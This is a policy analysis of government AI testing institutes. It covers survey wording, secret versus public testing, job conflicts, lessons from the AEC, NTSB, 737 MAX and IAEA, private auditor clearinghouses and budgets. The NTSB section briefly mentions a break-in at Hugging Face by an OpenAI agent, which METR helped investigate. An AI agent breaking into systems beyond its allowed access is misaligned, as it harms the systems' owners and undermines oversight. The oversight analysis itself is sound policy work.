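Measured public support for independent testing depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. "Should independent experts test AI before release?" mentions no drawbacks, and few people object to experts. Support might fall if the question mentioned a six-month delay or named the government department that would do the testing. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error is only about three percentage points, so a change in wording can easily shift the result more than chance would.

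People may also want the government to test AI but not trust the current government to do it. A survey should ask about support for testing and trust in the tester separately, and should ask about a named institute as well as "the government". Many respondents may never have heard of CAISSI, and their answers about it would then mostly reflect what they think of the federal government.

Researchers could test whether testing raises trust by giving a test report to some people, chosen at random, and comparing their trust in the product and the tester with that of people who didn't get one. Comparing Britain with the United States would be much less reliable, because people in the two countries have many other reasons to trust or distrust their institutions. A poll in which 80% of people said they wanted testing wouldn't show that testing raises trust.

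The most useful experiment would also vary the quality of the test. One group would read about a thorough test by an independent team, and another about a quick check controlled by the company, with the same clean result. If both groups felt equally reassured, people would be taking comfort from the reports regardless of how good the test was. Even if the thorough test reassured people more, the experiment would only measure what they think after reading one report, and trust in an institute may take years of reports to build.

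### Does an official test approve a product?

Critics could object that any government test will look like a seal of approval. Testers can write that they have not certified the model as safe, as the British and American institutes did in 2024, but a company may advertise only that the government tested it. Some small developers already fear that the White House review will have this effect.

Even a good test can give the public false reassurance. UK AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but a customer who knew only that British officials had tested the product might have assumed they had verified them. Test results for an AI model can also go out of date faster than a car's crash test results, because a company can change the model's safeguards overnight.

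The best reply is to make each result hard to misuse. The tester can publish the model's version, the date, the attacks it tried and the failures it found, and withdraw the result when the product changes substantially. It can also insist that companies link to the full report whenever they mention the test. Some people will still read only the headline. But without official tests, companies would still call their products safe, and customers would have even less to check those claims against.

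This reply doesn't work for a secret test. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government uses classified benchmarks to review new models, has not published the rules, and has refused to release key documents about them despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for access. Outsiders also can't assume that the agencies involved have enough staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of three responsible for setting up the benchmarks, has lost a third of its workforce. Companies whose models go through this review may appear to have official approval, while their customers learn nothing about how the models did.

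## Whether one institute can do all these jobs

Most of the jobs that people want government testers to do conflict over who may see the results, what the recipients may do with them, and who employs the testers. Agencies that review American models in secret, for example, can be useful to ministers and generals, but they can't reassure customers who never see the results. The tests themselves rarely cause conflict, since ten attempts to take over a simulated network are much the same whoever orders them.

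### Where the jobs conflict

An institute that assesses threats has to keep some results secret, which conflicts with publishing results to reassure the public. If it held back only its most alarming reports, attackers might guess what a missing report meant. Publishing every score 60 days after the test, however good or bad, would solve part of this problem, because attackers could learn nothing from a report's absence. Sixty days is long enough to patch a lot of software but much too short to produce a vaccine, so one institute could combine these two jobs more easily for hacking than for biology.

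An institute that controls releases needs the legal power to demand a model and block its launch, and companies need a way to appeal. Voluntary testing depends on companies' goodwill, which is easier to get when a bad finding can't stop a product. Even with legal power, the institute would want the developer's advice on getting the best performance out of the model, and a developer whose launch depends on the result has a reason to give poor advice. An institute that became a gatekeeper would gain access to uncooperative companies' models but might lose some of the help it had received from other developers.

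A security agency could be a poor gatekeeper for a different reason. A gatekeeper should care only about whether the release is safe, but if a new model found a way into software that a rival government uses, the NSA might want to exploit the flaw before anyone else heard of it.

Treaty verification requires testers whom a rival state will believe. If an American institute assessed Chinese models for Washington, Beijing would assume that its treaty inspectors were also collecting intelligence, and Washington would assume the same of a Chinese institute. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by sending an American and a Chinese inspector to training sites together. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested having American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Each side would trust its own reviewers, but companies on both sides would reveal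 trade secrets to competitors.

A body that promotes an industry is a poor judge of it, because bad results make promotion harder. The US centre has this problem because its instructions include enhancing American innovation and opposing burdensome foreign rules.

| Job | Secrecy | Independence needed from | Legal power | Access | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Test tasks and trade secrets only | Developers and their political allies | To demand models, block releases and hear appeals | Compulsory | Developers and courts |
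| Treaty verification | High, but members see the conclusions | Every member government | Inspection rights under the treaty | Chips, records and declared models | Other governments |
| Threat assessment | High | Developers | Little for published weights, more for closed models | Downloads, voluntary agreements and classified work | Security agencies and ministers |
| Public reassurance | Low | Developers and the government of the day | A right to publish | Repeated, including to the version customers use | Citizens |
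| Measurement | Test data only | Developers | None | Voluntary | Engineers, researchers and buyers |

One institute can combine measurement with any of the other jobs. Release control and public reassurance can conflict, even though both need independence and openness. Later bad news about a model embarrasses the institute that approved it, so the institute has a reason not to look for any. Such conflicts of interest have mattered greatly in nuclear power and aviation.

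### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and regulated it. In the 1960s critics said that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator. In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both development and regulation.

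The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), called the agency's regulators "weak and undernourished". In 1969 they received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC had for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8%. By 1974 their share was still only 14%. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split. The energy shortage also helped, because President Richard Nixon had wanted a single agency for energy research. President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

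The Senate committee did not think separation alone would make the regulator independent, so it insisted that the regulator have its own research staff. The original bill would have made the regulator rely on the development agency's researchers or on contractors. The committee expected most of the AEC's 54 managers of reactor safety research to transfer to the regulator. An AI regulator would be similarly dependent if it had no testers and had to rely on developers to interpret their own results.

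One job can also draw attention away from another within a regulator. An internal Atomic Energy Commission study found the protection of bomb-grade material against theft "entirely inadequate", partly because reactor safety got more attention. The committee therefore gave reactor safety and theft protection separate directors. The American review of AI models could neglect biology in the same way, because its threshold depends only on hacking.

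The comparison with the AEC is weaker on promotion. The AEC owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion, made nuclear weapons and developed the reactors it regulated. The US centre builds no frontier models, and its promotional duties come mostly from a commerce secretary's instructions, which a later secretary could withdraw without splitting the centre. The AEC's regulators could also refuse a licence. Dividing an AI institute that has little money and no such power might just produce two weak institutes.

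### Crash investigators and Boeing's 737 MAX

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967, then moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigator has to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. A crash may be partly the regulator's fault, in which case the department would have had to investigate itself.

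The board can't order an airline or manufacturer to do anything. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, and recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. That is the board's own count and leaves out open recommendations, but it suggests that a public tester can have influence without a veto.

AI testers work mostly before any harm occurs, so the board's work is more like investigating AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which METR helped investigate. Crashes are hard to hide, but a company may be the only one that knows about an AI incident. An AI investigator would therefore need compulsory incident reporting as well as independence.

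Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates the risk of delegating safety checks to the company being checked. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do some of the certification on its behalf. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by engineers, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

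Besides delegation, another problem was that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Hiring excellent AI testers would not help much if their managers could overrule them in private to please a company.

The FAA had legal authority over certification and chose to share it, while no American agency has comparable authority over AI models. Most proposals for private AI testing would also have outside firms do the work instead of the developer's employees. That removes one conflict of interest, but an outside firm still has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it.

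### Nuclear inspectors and confidential findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It protects industrial secrets. It gives its detailed yearly findings to member governments and publishes a summary with broad conclusions about groups of countries. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. A treaty body for AI could likewise publish a conclusion and keep the evidence confidential, which would give citizens some reassurance.

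The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also inspects for diversion to weapons, so one agency can sometimes do both promotion and verification. But the IAEA does not favour one country's reactors over another's, and its inspectors look for a use of nuclear material that it does not promote. An American AI centre that has to favour American products while comparing them with Chinese ones has a more direct conflict.

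Even an international inspection agency struggles to look neutral. Governments can refuse particular inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Iran did in 2023. Iran has also objected to the agency's use of information from rival states' intelligence services.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty, are recognised nuclear powers, which decide for themselves which sites to open to the IAEA. They would have to accept much more inspection for AI than they do for nuclear material.

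### One central hub

The simplest design gives most of the work to the existing US centre. Egan and colleagues want it to be the lead agency on AI risks. Fist and colleagues want a "central hub" whose evaluations other agencies use for their own purposes. The NSA would help the hub judge how useful models are in real hacking operations.

The best argument for a hub is that people with the right skills are scarce. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, cited a "substantial gap" between demand for responsible-AI experts and the supply of people ready to do the work. If five agencies each needed ten specialists in drawing out models' dangerous abilities, they would compete for the same people. A hub could test a model once and send the results to all five. Companies would also have a single point of contact.

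The proposed hub, however, would have several of the conflicts in the table. It would test companies' models, place staff inside the companies, pay them for some of their safety work and help lead the development of treaty verification. Fist and colleagues see the centre's place in the Commerce Department as an advantage, because the department already has experts on chips, export controls and the AI industry. But the department also helps American companies sell abroad. If political staff gained control of the hub's findings, no other government tester would have the skill to contradict them.

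Dividing the jobs would fix some of these problems. The hub could run the tests while a separate authority decided on releases and another body investigated incidents. Those two bodies would each still need enough experts to question the hub's work, so the staff savings would be smaller than with a hub that did everything.

### Separate bodies for classified and public work

A second design gives the secret tests to a security agency and the public ones to a civilian institute. The United States has moved towards this without a plan. The NSA decides which models cross the classified hacking threshold, while the civilian centre, CAISI, still publishes guidance and some assessments. Senator Ted Budd came close to recommending this arrangement. He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to keep publishing.

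If a civilian institute and an intelligence agency split the work, readers would know what each was for. A civilian institute that held few secrets would have less reason to withhold a report, and the intelligence agency would not have to reassure the public. Companies could also talk to the civilian testers without wondering whether the information would reach an intelligence agency.

The civilian testers would understand some dangers less well, though, because knowledge of real attacks is often classified. They might publish a reassuring result about a model that the NSA knew to be dangerous. The security agency could ask them to delay publication, but it might also use such requests to bury embarrassing findings. An independent official with access to both sets of results could decide such disputes. Both bodies would also need people who are good at elicitation, and there are not many.

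The trend in late 2026 was towards putting security officials in charge. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence leads the president's new AI force. That could help with threat assessment, but Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the government was already being sued over the testing details it had kept from the public.

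Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some progressives in Congress want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence alongside a ban on superintelligence. A department would have more political weight than a small centre inside NIST. But if it did every job, it would contain the same conflicts, as the AEC did.

### Accredited private testers

The third design keeps the government out of most of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, set minimum standards and assign auditors to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits. According to the proposal, AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose. That overlooks UK AISI's published results, but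 it describes most of what American customers see.

Assigning auditors to developers makes the largest difference. If two of ten accredited auditors are lenient, a developer that picks its own auditor can hire a lenient one every year. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the developer has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one in any year and a 4% chance of getting one two years in a row. Under random assignment, strict auditors also lose no business by being strict.

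The clearinghouse resembles the oversight of financial auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which created a non-profit board to oversee companies' auditors, as the NTIA describes. Companies still choose their auditors under that system, so the clearinghouse would go further. But accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, while AI testers disagree about what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

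The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because it expects federal agencies to lose independence. It cites two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. If the Federation is right about their effect, Congress could no longer protect an AI regulator's independence as well as it once protected the nuclear regulator's.

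A president could put pressure on the clearinghouse too, since it would be a federal body. Officials might withdraw a critical auditor's accreditation, for example. But changing a particular finding would be harder, because the auditor would not work for the government.

The supply of independent auditors is a bigger problem. Some White House officials and company executives told Curi that existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Christiano has also worked at the US centre, so hiring government testers would not solve the problem of the field's small size.

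In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluators also depend on donors from effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. He questions how independent evaluators can be when the same people keep appearing on their boards. This problem differs from industry money because donors who fear AI are more likely to bias a tester towards finding danger than towards clearing a product. A clearinghouse with varied sources of funding could reduce both problems, provided it accredited some auditors from outside the existing group.

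Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are federal employees, backed by an agency that can shut down a reactor. Evaluators who work inside AI companies are sometimes compared to them, but a private evaluator invited in by a company has neither that status nor that backing. An opt-in clearinghouse would not provide either, and careless developers could stay out of it. The proposal is therefore better suited to public reassurance than to controlling releases, and it would do little for classified threat assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

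### What each budget could pay for

Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for 2026. That is about an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The gap in capacity is slightly smaller, because the US centre borrows specialists from the NSA and other agencies. Its finances have also been less secure than a steady $10 million a year would make them. In 2024 it received a further $10 million from a government modernisation fund, but agencies usually have to repay such money within five years, as Egan and colleagues explain.

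Egan and colleagues set out a budget of $59.2 million a year. It would pay for 100 staff at $342,000 each, including benefits and overheads, plus $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing power. The staff would include ten specialists in each of hacking, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, and 20 general evaluators and scientists.

Overall, that is $592,000 per employee. The table uses this figure to estimate how many staff other budgets could support, except where a proposal gives its own number.

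| Yearly budget | Source | Staff | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, 2026 | About 17 | Measurement and some threat assessment, with borrowed experts |
| $20 million | House bill, June 2026 | About 34 | Regular threat assessments and public reports, or the testing for a release gate |
| $59.2 million | Egan and colleagues | 100 | Threat assessment in several fields, with detailed public reports |
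| About $80 million | Britain's present level | About 135 at American costs | The same, plus long projects to build harder tests |
| $84 million | Fist and colleagues | 184 | The same, plus staff inside the companies |
| $50–100 million | America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank | About 84 to 169 | At the top of the range, most domestic jobs, if the law allowed them |

If 30 models a year each needed six people for eight weeks, testing for a release gate would occupy about 31 people and cost roughly $18 million a year at the same rate. Lawyers and a second team for appeals would add to that. Even so, money is a smaller obstacle to a gate than the lack of a law.

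Computing power is a modest expense too. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $5 million would pay for almost 30,000 such runs. Most of the money has to go on people who can design the tests and understand the results. METR-style reviews of internal research at five companies would take about a dozen people, most of the staff that the centre's present budget could support.

Public reassurance needs little extra money. The centre already tests American models, so it would mainly need permission to publish a short report on each one. Treaty verification would cost more than any of the budgets in the table could cover. The IAEA spends well over $100 million a year on nuclear verification, and a treaty like MIRI's would also require inspectors to track chips all over the world. Even with enough money, an American institute would not be neutral.

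Congress may settle on much less than the think tanks want. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced the $20 million bill, which would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. If the cap stays, the centre may have to spend any extra money on outside contractors, many of them from the same small group of evaluators.
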